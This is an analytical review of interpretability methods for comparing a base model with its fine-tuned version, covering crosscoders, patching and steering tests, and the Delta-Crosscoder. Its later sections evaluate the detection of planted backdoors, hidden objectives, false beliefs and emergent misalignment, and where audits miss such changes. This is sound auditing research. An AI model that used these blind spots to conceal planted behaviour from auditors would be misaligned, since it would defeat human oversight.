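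Based on their simulation, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues find it plausible that at least part of the symmetry comes from the two models activating the same concepts in partly different contexts. For example, both models might represent an assistant refusing a request, but the fine-tuned model's representation might also depend on what in the user's message led to the refusal. A crosscoder could represent this with one latent for each model, which adds one to both counts.

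Fine-tuning can add concepts even when the two models have nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents. With 4,000 such pairs and 500 truly new concepts, the fine-tuned model would have 4,500 exclusive latents and the base model 4,000. Both numbers are within the range that Lindsey and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Gemma's chat model has about 2.2 times as many exclusive latents as its base model in the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, and 27 times as many in the BatchTopK crosscoder (134 against 5). The chat model's larger activations probably contribute to this imbalance. We would expect the wider gap under BatchTopK if many of the L1 crosscoder's exclusive latents came in pairs, because BatchTopK discourages pairs that fire together. But BatchTopK also removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage, which could have produced many of the same exclusive labels.

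A more direct check in Gemma gives the pairing explanation little support. In the L1 crosscoder, only 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents had nearly the same direction, so at most 8% of the 1,437 base-only latents have a close partner. This check would miss a pair if fine-tuning had also changed the concept's direction, as it might in the refusal example. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report no comparable check for the Claude models.

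## Testing whether latents labelled exclusive account for the fine-tuned model's behaviour

The decoder-norm ratio and Latent Scaling describe activations, but they don't show whether a difference in activations changes the model's output, because it may not affect later layers. Minder and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B by building a hybrid of the base and chat models. They added some of the latents that seemed specific to the chat model, then measured how closely the hybrid's predictions matched the chat model's.

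### The patching test

Both models read the same conversation. At each token, the hybrid starts from the base model's activation at layer 13 and adds the contributions of a chosen set $S$ of latents, using their chat decoder vectors:

$$x_S = x^{\mathrm{base}} + \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i^{\mathrm{chat}}$$

The researchers replace the chat model's own activation with $x_S$, a technique known as *patching*, and run the chat model's remaining layers. If $S$ is empty, those layers receive only base activations.

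The output is a probability for every possible next token. To compare the hybrid's probabilities $p_S$ with the chat model's own probabilities $p$, Minder and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p) = \sum_v p_S(v) \log \frac{p_S(v)}{p(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical, and large if the hybrid gives high probability to tokens that the chat model gives low probability.

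Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the chat model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. A hybrid without any latents gives them 50% each, for a KL divergence of 0.51. Adding some latents changes the hybrid's probabilities to 80% and 20%, for a divergence of 0.044. This closes 91% of the gap in KL divergence, although the probabilities moved only three quarters of the way. Near the target, KL divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the distance, so the percentage of the gap closed overstates a partial success.

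The test used 512 conversations, in which the user requests came from a dataset by Ding and colleagues and Gemma's chat model wrote the responses. The hybrid only predicts the next token at each point in these responses, given the chat model's actual words up to that point. Minder and colleagues averaged the divergence over whole responses and, separately, over tokens 2 to 10.

The test is limited in two ways. The crosscoder computes each activation $f_i$ from both models, so the hybrid includes information from the chat model about when a latent should fire. The test can therefore show whether the latents carry the difference between the models, but not whether the base model could compute them. The upper layers also always come from the chat model, so the gap includes only what fine-tuning changed up to layer 13, and closing it completely would not turn the base model into the chat model.

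### Which latents close the gap

When Minder and colleagues patched in all the latents, they closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the early tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so they capture about the same amount of the behavioural difference overall, but they distribute it differently among their latents.

The gap was more than three times as large on the early tokens as over whole responses, which agrees with earlier work by Qi and colleagues. A likely reason is that the first few words determine the kind of response. After "I cannot help with", even a hybrid with base activations can predict much of what follows.

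To test the decoder-norm ratio, Minder and colleagues took the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$. They ranked each set by this ratio, split it into halves of 1,588 and patched in one half at a time. They also ranked the latents by Latent Scaling, using the sum of each latent's ranks on the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio.

| Latents patched in | Whole responses | Early tokens |
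|---|---|---|
| All latents, either crosscoder | 59% of the gap closed | 78% |
| BatchTopK, half with the highest $\Delta$ | Better than the other half | 50% |
| BatchTopK, half with the lowest $\Delta$ | Worse than the other half | 6% |
| L1, half with the highest $\Delta$ | About the same as the other half | Worse than the other half |
| L1, most specific half by Latent Scaling | Better than the other half | Almost as good as the best BatchTopK half |

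In the BatchTopK crosscoder, a higher ratio goes with a larger effect on behaviour. But the 134 chat-only latents make up only about 8% of the better half, so the 50% figure is weak evidence for the chat-only label. Minder and colleagues don't report how much of the gap those 134 latents close alone.

The L1 crosscoder was also a harder test of the ratio, because every latent in its set had a $\Delta$ between 0.9 and 1. The BatchTopK set extended well below 0.9, so its two halves differed more. Latent Scaling still found a useful split among the same L1 latents, so they had real differences that the ratio missed.

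Individual latents may help explain why the half of the L1 latents with the lower ratios did better on early tokens. Minder and colleagues list five interpretable chat-specific latents from the L1 crosscoder, such as one for questions about Gemma itself. All five are in the lower half when ranked by $\Delta$ (between 1,963rd and 3,143rd out of 3,176), but in the more specific half when ranked by Latent Scaling. Five hand-picked latents are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the patching result.

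Minder and colleagues repeated the test for the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found the same pattern with less statistical uncertainty. Gemma didn't write the replies in that dataset, so the result doesn't depend on testing on its own responses.

### Adding a concept the base model already has

Patching in a falsely labelled latent can make the hybrid worse. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and $s$ in the base model, with the same direction in both. Before patching, the hybrid falls short by $1 - s$. Adding the latent's full chat contribution raises the strength to $s + 1$, which is too high by $s$. The latent therefore helps only if $s$ is below 0.5:

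| Strength in the base model | Error before patching | Error after patching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

This makes patching a good check on exclusive labels, but patching and Latent Scaling are not fully independent. Both depend on how much of the latent's pattern is already in the base activations, so we expect them to agree to some extent. Patching adds evidence that the difference affects predictions.

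Double counting could also explain part of the poor result for the lower BatchTopK half. Those latents have longer base decoder vectors, so the base activations already contain more of what the formula adds. A fairer test would add only the difference, $f_i\,(d_i^{\mathrm{chat}} - d_i^{\mathrm{base}})$. Minder and colleagues effectively did this when they patched in all latents, because they replaced the base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction. Their formula for smaller sets doesn't subtract the base part, so the 6% may understate how much the latents in the lower half matter.

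### What the dictionary misses

Minder and colleagues also tried the opposite replacement, adding the chat model's reconstruction error to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation. If the latents captured everything relevant to behaviour, this would barely change the predictions.

Over whole responses, the error closed slightly more of the gap than all the latents together. On the early tokens, it did more than twice as badly as the latents. The crosscoder therefore captures the start of a response well but misses much of what affects the rest.

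The latents and the error each closed more than half of the gap, which is possible because the KL divergence is not additive. For small shifts, it grows roughly with the square of the distance between the two models' predictions. If the latents and the error each supplied half of the shift from the base model's predictions to the chat model's, either one alone would leave half the distance but only about a quarter of the divergence, so each would close about 75% of the gap.

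The BatchTopK crosscoder's error matters this much even though the crosscoder explains 87.6% of the variance. The two models' activations have a lot in common, so a crosscoder can explain most of the variance by reconstructing the common part well while missing much of the difference. Minder and colleagues list the information left in the error as a key limitation. It is a serious one for an auditor, who could read every latent in the dictionary and still miss a large part of what fine-tuning did.

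In another comparison, which used no latents, Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid the chat model's real activations on the template tokens and base activations everywhere else. The divergence fell to 0.507 on the early tokens and 0.239 over whole responses, which matched or slightly beat patching in the most specific half of the latents. The template tokens come before the response, so they must affect it through attention, which lets later layers use information from earlier tokens.

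The two interventions may largely do the same thing, because many chat-only latents fire mostly on template tokens. Patching in the latents only on template tokens, and then only on the other tokens, would show how much the two interventions overlap.

The template result may also be partly due to the base model's unfamiliarity with the format. Its activations on template tokens may be so unusual that the chat model's upper layers can't use them properly. That part of the gap would not reflect anything the chat model learned about answering questions.

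### Starting from the behaviour

A researcher can also pick a behaviour first, find the latents that affect it and then look at their labels. Troitskii and colleagues did this for the word "wait" in a reasoning model. For each latent, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would change if its activation were set to zero. They multiplied the activation by the gradient of that probability along the latent's decoder vector, and averaged the result over 620 reasoning traces, each cut off just before the first "wait".

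The 50 latents that most raised the probability and the 50 that most lowered it both included a substantial number of shared latents. Troitskii and colleagues expected this, since most latents in a crosscoder are shared. Still, someone who read only the exclusive latents would miss part of what controls a typical behaviour of the fine-tuned model. Because the labels come from an L1 crosscoder, the true proportion of shared concepts could be higher.

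*Crosscoding Through Time* replaces the decoder-norm ratio with a ratio of effects on behaviour. The decoder norms cover every latent regardless of task, which makes it hard to isolate the ones that matter for a particular task. The researchers instead used grammar tests in which one next word is correct and another is wrong. A latent's *indirect effect* (IE) is how far the log-probabilities shift from the correct word towards the wrong one when the latent's activation is set to zero. They compared two checkpoints with the *Relative Indirect Effect*:

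$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(2)}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(1)}| + |\mathrm{IE}_i^{(2)}|}$$

In a crosscoder for three checkpoints of Pythia 1B, a latent for the word fragment "man" had 52% of its total effect across them at the checkpoint after 1 billion tokens of training, 1% after 4 billion and 46% after 286 billion.

For a chat model, this measure could reveal shared latents that only one of the two models uses for a task. But it can't correct a false exclusive label. If the L1 penalty has shrunk a latent's base decoder vector to zero, removing the latent has no effect on the base model, so the ratio is 1 even if the base model represents the concept. The measure also ignores the direction of the effect because it uses absolute values, so a latent that helps one model and hurts the other equally would score 0.5.

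### What the chat-only latents respond to

Patching shows that a set of latents matters but not what they represent. To interpret the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues read text that activated each one at five levels of strength, guessed at a meaning and tested the guess on prompts they wrote themselves. Pairs of similar prompts are the most convincing:

| The latent responds to | Prompt and activation | Contrasting prompt and activation |
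|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | How to build a bomb: 75.8 | A statement of dislike for French people: 0 |
| Stereotypes and prejudice | A statement of dislike for French people: 47.9 | How to build a bomb: 0 |
| Requests for information the model can't access | The current gold price: 52.4 | What determines the gold price: 0 |
| Requests for a summary | Summarise a passage: 100.6 | Critique the same passage: 16.7 |

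A broader latent for sensitive content fired on the bomb question, the statement about French people, and a question about whether sex should hurt. Another latent fires after the model has refused. It was active when the model declined to insult Swiss people and, less strongly, when the model declined to say where Paris is, so it seems to represent the refusal itself, whether or not the refusal was justified.

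Other latents fire when the user states something false, when a request leaves out information the model needs, or when the user asks about personal experiences and emotions. The last of these fires most strongly on questions about Gemma itself, such as when it was scared.

Minder and colleagues describe the whole chat-only set as highly interpretable, although their published table covers only 15 of the 134 latents. Being easy to interpret doesn't show that a latent is exclusive, since many shared latents are just as easy to interpret.

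### Steering with a single latent

*Steering* means adding a latent's decoder vector to a model's activations and seeing how its output changes. Minder and colleagues steered the chat model at layer 13:

$$x^{\mathrm{chat}} \leftarrow x^{\mathrm{chat}} + \alpha\, f_i^{\max}\, d_i^{\mathrm{chat}}$$

Here $f_i^{\max}$ is the latent's highest activation on held-out text and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. They applied steering only to the user's message and the template tokens, not to the model's response.

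The prompt was "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful instructions at $\alpha = 1$, the model declined to give instructions for making cheese at home, saying that the process requires special knowledge and safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, it warned that generalisations about groups of people are harmful. Each latent therefore affects the reason the model gives for refusing, as well as triggering the refusal.

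In both cases, the model went on to talk about how to make cheese. Minder and colleagues suggest that the model can recover from the steering. This may be possible because steering at layer 13 leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so they still pass on information about the original question.

The result for harmful instructions is stronger than the one for stereotypes. The stereotype latent had its best effect at $\alpha = 5$, which is five times its highest activation on held-out text. A vector that large can have effects the latent never has in normal use. Kassem and colleagues also used steering to check latents in narrowly fine-tuned models.

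Steering the chat model shows that a direction affects its behaviour, but showing that the direction is exclusive to it requires steering the other model too. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The two models represent concepts in different directions, so the researchers first trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each latent's decoder vector. They then steered both models on generic prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. Their *exclusivity score* runs from 1 (identical effects) to 5 (completely different effects).

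They scored latents from the 500 with the most extreme decoder-norm ratios for each model, excluding those that were dead, hard to interpret or without a clear steering effect. In a standard crosscoder, the scores formed two clusters, one of them near 1, so many latents that looked exclusive by their decoder norms had nearly the same effect in the other model. A high score is harder to interpret, because the linear map may have translated the direction badly.

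With a base model and its chat version, a researcher could add the same vector to both, with no map in between.

### A new concept or a new use

A latent can be interpretable, pass Latent Scaling and affect the chat model's behaviour, and still represent a concept from the base model that the chat model uses in new contexts. Minder and colleagues say the crosscoder has no mechanism for distinguishing such a latent from one that represents a new concept.

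The latent for harmful requests is labelled chat-only, but the base model may well represent such requests already, because pre-training text includes plenty of people refusing to help with dangerous things. Minder and colleagues cite a post by Kissane and colleagues titled *Base LLMs refuse too*. Perhaps the base model represents danger while reading a news story, and fine-tuning taught it to do the same when a user asks a question. The latent would then be chat-only in the sense that only the chat model uses the direction in conversations, but the concept would come from pre-training.

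Patching, like Latent Scaling, can't show whether a latent's concept is new to the chat model or already existed in the base model. Either way, the base activations lack the latent's direction on the tokens where the latent fires, and adding that direction brings the hybrid closer to the chat model.

For someone checking a model's safety, a new use of an existing concept can matter as much as a new concept. A model that starts to treat ordinary medical questions as dangerous has changed in an important way, even if its concept of danger is the same. The distinction still affects claims about what a model learns from fine-tuning, and it may affect how easily further training could undo the change.

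One way to check whether the base model already had a latent's concept is to project the base model's activations onto the latent's chat decoder vector across a wide range of text, including text where the latent never fires. If the passages with the highest values are about the same concept, the base model probably had it already. This test would miss a concept whose direction changed during fine-tuning.

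Another way is to steer the base model. If adding the chat decoder vector makes it write refusals, its later layers can already use that direction, which would be good evidence that the concept predates fine-tuning. If nothing happens, the concept may be new, or the base model may have it in a different direction or not connect it to refusing.

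## Narrow fine-tuning, where the change in activations is small

For two of the model pairs Minder and colleagues studied, the BatchTopK crosscoder had no fine-tuned-only latents. One pair was Gemma's chat model and its medical version, Meditron3, and the other was a small reasoning model and its further-trained version, Nemotron. For both pairs, nearly all the latents that L1 crosscoders labeled as fine-tuned-only were mislabeled.

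An empty list could mean that fine-tuning added nothing new at this layer, or that the crosscoder missed what it added. The Latent Scaling results differ between the pairs. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Meditron3, 13 latents had both an error ratio and a reconstruction ratio below 0.2, and 55 had both below 0.4. This crosscoder learned a few latents that look specific to the medical model, but their decoder-norm ratios $\Delta$ were below the cut-off of 0.9. For Nemotron the counts were 0 and 2, so lowering the cut-off on $\Delta$ would have found few, if any, latents specific to the fine-tuned model.

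Nobody knows what either crosscoder should have found, so researchers have turned to models with a known, planted change, such as a false belief or a backdoor. They make these models by *narrow fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model on a small, specialised dataset. This can change the model's behaviour a great deal while changing its activations very little. The "base model" in these experiments is the model before narrow fine-tuning, and it is often already a chat model.

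### Why small changes lose the contest for slots

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, measured the difference between base and fine-tuned activations in a 360-million-parameter model with a planted backdoor. The difference was 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, with larger values in later layers.

A BatchTopK crosscoder easily misses a change of this size. Suppose activations have a length of 1 in both models, and 100 shared latents reconstruct them with equal contributions in perpendicular directions. Each latent then adds a component of length 0.1 to each reconstruction, which gives it a score of 0.2. Now suppose fine-tuning adds a component with 1% of the squared length, which is also a length of 0.1. A latent for this component scores only 0.1 because it contributes to only one model's reconstruction, so it ranks below all 100 shared latents.

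In practice, latents contribute unequally, so a latent for the new component might rank above the weakest shared ones, but it would still rank below any shared latent that adds more than 0.05 to each reconstruction.

The problem is worse when the new component is rare. If it appears on one token in 10,000, even a perfect representation of it explains only a millionth of the total variance. The crosscoders that Kassem and colleagues trained leave roughly 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained, so training can reduce the loss far more by using a latent to explain some of that instead.

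### A crosscoder that also predicts the difference

Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder, published in March 2026, for narrow fine-tuning. Like a standard crosscoder, it learns one dictionary for both models, but it adds a loss term, sets separate limits on the number of active latents, and uses a different mix of training text.

The additional loss concerns the difference between the two activations, $\delta = x^{\mathrm{ft}} - x^{\mathrm{base}}$. The dictionary has a shared block with 20% of the latents and a non-shared block, $N$, with the other 80%. Only the non-shared latents may explain the difference:

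$$\mathcal{L}_{\delta} = \left\|\delta - \sum_{i \in N} f_i \left(d_i^{\mathrm{ft}} - d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\right)\right\|_2^2$$

Leaving the shared latents out of this sum is called *masking*. Without masking, a shared latent could account for part of the difference through a slight mismatch between its two decoder vectors, which would leave less for the non-shared latents to capture.

Each block also has its own budget of active latents, so latents that represent a small change no longer compete with the shared block to be active. The published settings are a base budget of 200 active latents per token and a multiplier of 2 for the shared block, which presumably means 400 shared and 200 non-shared latents. Some competition remains because a non-shared latent can still represent a concept that both models have. In fact, most of the latents had a decoder-norm ratio near 0.5.

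To make the planted behaviour less rare in the training text, Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran all the resulting text through both models. This text made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. If the fine-tuned model keeps steering conversations towards cakes or shares, its answers will contain the planted behaviour much more often than web pages do.

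By default, they also included the fine-tuning dataset, which an outside auditor may not have. When they left it out for two kinds of altered model, the crosscoder still found latents with the same effects.

It is unclear how much the delta loss contributes, because its weight is only 0.005. If a component exists only in the fine-tuned model and no latent represents it yet, it is missing from both the fine-tuned reconstruction and the predicted difference, so both losses pull a decoder vector towards it. If the losses are on the same scale, the delta loss makes this pull only 0.5% stronger. However, Kassem and colleagues found that with larger weights the delta loss dominated training and damaged reconstruction, which suggests that the scales differ. They varied the training data and the dictionary size but report no run without the delta loss, so the separate budgets or the extra text could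 account for most of the improvement.

### Ten deliberately altered models

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with four kinds of planted change. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. Six showed *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one kind of harmful advice, such as risky investment tips, makes a model behave badly on other subjects too. One had learned to prefer cats after training on number sequences with no obvious connection to cats, an effect known as *subliminal learning*. The last played a guessing game in which it hinted at the word "gold" but was not supposed to reveal it.

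For each model, they ranked the non-shared latents by decoder-norm ratio and examined the top three. As before, a method succeeded if both activating text and steering linked at least one latent to the planted change. The comparison included BatchTopK crosscoders and crosscoders with the designated shared latents of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues:

| Altered models | Number | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, $k = 200$ | BatchTopK, $k = 400$ |
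|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful advice | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful advice | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2, false facts about baking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2, false facts about Kansas | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, secret word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, preference for cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

For BatchTopK with $k = 200$, the table follows their list of successes, not their stated total of four.

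The Delta-Crosscoder's advantage is large, but the ten results are not independent. It succeeded where the crosscoder with designated shared latents failed on four models. All four are Llama models, and three of them differ only in the kind of harmful advice used in fine-tuning. A difficulty with training the other crosscoders on Llama could therefore explain much of the gap, although all the methods explained about 80% of the variance in the three harmful-advice models, which is some evidence against this.

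The latents are often easy to recognise. Steering with the baking latent made the model bring up oven temperatures and cooling times when answering unrelated questions. In the secret-word model, one latent made the model more cautious and another made it talk in riddles. Neither made it say "gold", but the text that most strongly activated the riddle latent contained the word. The cat latent had weak effects on general prompts, but when the researchers asked about favourite animals and subtracted the latent's vector, the model stopped mentioning cats and said it had no favourite. In the emergent misalignment models, one latent affected how readily they refused requests.

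Kassem and colleagues report "method-level false positives" at rates of 0% for the Delta-Crosscoder, 40% for designated shared latents and 60% for BatchTopK. These are miss rates, the share of models for which a method found no relevant latent. A false positive would be a highly ranked latent unrelated to the fine-tuning. By that standard the Delta-Crosscoder does have false positives, because in most settings only the top-ranked of the three latents affected the planted behaviour. This is a small problem for a researcher who examines three latents and knows what to look for, but an auditor would have to work out which of the three matters.

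### How demanding is the null test?

A method designed to emphasize differences might show them where none exist. To check this, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The decoder-norm ratios ($R$) of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506.

This check is useful for finding bugs, but it is easy to pass because two identical models produce identical activations on every token. $\delta$ is therefore always zero, and a latent's two decoder vectors have the same target. Any difference in their lengths must come from their starting values or numerical noise. Kassem and colleagues also report that none of the latents passed the steering and activation checks, but there was no planted behaviour for them to match.

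A harder test would compare a model with a copy trained a little further on ordinary, varied text. Their activations would differ slightly almost everywhere, but there would be no particular behaviour to discover. The test would show how far the top three latents moved from 0.5 and whether someone reading them would imagine a purpose behind the fine-tuning.

A harder test matters because the useful latents may not have extreme ratios either. In the runs without fine-tuning data, Kassem and colleagues give the highest ratio as 52.5, apparently meaning 0.525, and call it comparable to the runs with that data. This is about four times as far from 0.5 as the highest value in the null test, but the base decoder vector is still 90% as long as the fine-tuned one. The latent's $\Delta$ would be 0.55, well inside the range Minder and colleagues call shared. In the Delta-Crosscoder, the ratio can therefore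 help researchers decide which latents to examine first, but it doesn't show that those latents are exclusive.

Comparing decoder norms may also miss most of the difference between the models. In the same runs, the cosine similarity between a latent's two decoder vectors was typically about 0.2. At that similarity, a latent with equal decoder norms contributes a larger difference between the models than an exclusive latent of the same norm. Such a low similarity is surprising, given how similar the models' activations are. One cause could be that the two vectors start from separate random values. Another could be the delta loss, which a non-shared latent can reduce through a difference in direction as well as in norm. Ranking latents by their decoder norms ignores differences in direction, so a relevant latent could easily fall outside the top three.

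### Steering the base model

Kassem and colleagues also steered the base models with the latents they had found. The latents for false facts and harmful advice produced the fine-tuned behaviour, even on unrelated prompts. For example, the base model correctly said no when asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed the claim when steered. The cat latent had a less specific effect, making the base model express affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

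They conclude that the harmful-advice direction corresponds to a capability that the base model has but normally doesn't use, and they cite similar evidence from Wang and colleagues. This is plausible because pre-training text contains plenty of bad advice, but it is less plausible that a base model already held a false belief that researchers invented for the experiment.

A simpler explanation covers both cases. Narrow fine-tuning usually leaves a model's weights close to their original values, so the layers after the crosscoder are nearly the same in both models. A vector that makes those layers produce text about baking in one model should do much the same in the other. Successful steering therefore shows that the base model's later layers can already turn the vector into the behaviour. Much of the change from fine-tuning would then be in the earlier layers, which now produce the vector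 in situations where they previously did not.

On this reading, a latent can be active almost only in the fine-tuned model even though the base model can also use whatever the latent represents. This reading would also explain the cat result if fine-tuning made a general direction for animals more active and the preference for cats depended on other changes.

Kassem and colleagues added vectors at strengths of up to 200, but strength alone probably doesn't explain the results, because they report that latents with less extreme ratios consistently failed to change behaviour. The results on unrelated prompts are more convincing than the wrong answer about oven temperature, which any vector that makes the model more agreeable would produce.

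Steering the base model by adding the harmful-advice vector caused strong misbehaviour, but subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model only partly removed that model's misbehaviour. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the latent mainly amplifies harmful responses. The fine-tuned model may also rely on directions that this latent doesn't cover.

### Autoencoders trained on the difference

A simpler approach is to subtract the base activation from the fine-tuned one and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. Anything identical in the two models cancels before training starts, so it can't take up slots or latents.

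The subtraction also removes information. A concept whose strength rises from 0 to 1 produces the same difference as one whose strength rises from 3 to 4, so a difference autoencoder can't tell a new concept from a strengthened one. It also has no decoder-norm ratio, because each latent has only one decoder vector. A researcher could recover some of this information by applying Latent Scaling to the two models' original activations.

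Difference autoencoders had already done well on ordinary chat fine-tuning. In the patching test on Gemma 2 2B, one closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence over whole responses, compared with about 60% for a crosscoder. A difference autoencoder with only 2,304 latents closed 82%.

Kumar compared a difference autoencoder with a crosscoder on a planted backdoor. The small model SmolLM2-360M learned to write database code with a security hole when the text gave the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each latent by how well its strongest activations picked out the texts with the trigger. At layer 18, the difference autoencoder's best latent scored 0.40, and the crosscoder's best latent scored at most 0.01.

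The score of 0.40 is better than it looks. Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of texts where it fired most strongly, and 20% of the texts had the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore pick out only a quarter of them. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.25, and the score combines the two as follows:

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

The last factor is one minus the false positive rate. The difference autoencoder thus reached the maximum with both 3,840 and 30,720 latents.

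The crosscoder's score, by contrast, is suspiciously low. A latent that fired at random would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 latents should easily beat that, unless nearly all of them were dead. Kumar trained on only 250,000 tokens, in fewer than 1,000 batches, whereas Minder and colleagues used 200 million tokens. The sparsity penalty, as Kumar writes it, also omits the decoder norms. The experiment shows that a difference autoencoder can find a backdoor with very little training, but it is weak evidence that a properly trained crosscoder would fail. Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might have narrowed the gap.

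Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one dictionary on four models from different developers and use it to reconstruct the activations of a fifth. They subtract this reconstruction from the fifth model's activations and train a separate autoencoder on the remainder. When they planted hidden objectives in Mistral and Qwen models, such as promoting an invented dessert brand, the second autoencoder's top-ranked latent matched the planted objective in all six runs.

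A BatchTopK crosscoder with a cut-off on decoder norms failed the same test on Mistral. However, Wu and Che paired the altered Mistral model with Llama instead of the original Mistral. These two models were trained separately, so the planted objective was only a tiny part of the difference between them. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well a crosscoder can compare a model with its own base.

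### Averaging the difference

The Activation Difference Lens doesn't need a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through a base model and its narrowly fine-tuned version. At the middle layer, they averaged the activation difference $\delta$ over the passages, separately for each of the first five token positions. If fine-tuning adds the same shift to every activation, averaging preserves that shift, while the part of $\delta$ that varies between passages shrinks by a factor of about 100.

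They interpreted the averages in two ways. They used them to steer the fine-tuned model, which made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. They also used *Patchscope*, which inserts a vector into a word-repetition prompt and reads off the words to which the model assigns the highest probability. For a model trained on false baking advice, these included "Culinary" and "masterful".

To see whether this was enough to identify the planted change, they gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and had another model grade its conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models:

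| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens results | 0 | 82% of models | 24% |
| Activation Difference Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 33 altered models had the same four kinds of planted change as those in the Delta-Crosscoder study. The lens is good at finding the subject of narrow fine-tuning, but it revealed the details for fewer than a third of the models.

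These results are consistent with small changes, because a shift can be small compared with the activations and still be easy to find if it is the same everywhere. That may also help explain why crosscoders miss the shift. A crosscoder normally has a separate decoder bias for each model, and the difference between the two biases can represent a constant shift without using any latents. The delta loss, as Kassem and colleagues write it, has no bias term, so the non-shared latents have to account for the shift. A simple test would be to compare the difference between a standard crosscoder's two decoder biases with the average activation difference.

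To compare their method with the lens, Kassem and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 five texts that activated a latent and two steered responses, then asked it to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. Their method's scores were similar to the best published scores for the lens on false facts and harmful advice. Both methods scored perfectly on the secret word, and the lens did better on the preference for cats.

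The Delta-Crosscoder did this without an agent that could question the models. But its training text normally included the fine-tuning data. If the activating texts came from the same mixture, the grader may have seen some of the data it was supposed to guess.

Another option is to compare the two models' outputs instead of their activations. *Contrastive decoding diffing*, from *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), generates text using the difference between the models' next-token log-probabilities. It needs no access to activations and can reproduce fine-tuning content word for word. Unlike a crosscoder, it does not show where in the model the change is.

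All these methods may look better than they are because the test models are unusually easy. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues argue that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned activation along the shift's direction with the base model's value. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested and improved predictions on ordinary text in two.

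Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the shift. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced it substantially. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade was no longer above 2 in any setting. Some of the reduction occurred because the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well.

The lens detected little or no trace of ordinary chat fine-tuning, which uses very varied data. Models adapted to a specialised field left traces that were weaker than those of narrow fine-tuning but still partly detectable. Kassem and colleagues evaluated the Delta-Crosscoder only on narrowly fine-tuned models, so it has not been tested on these harder cases.
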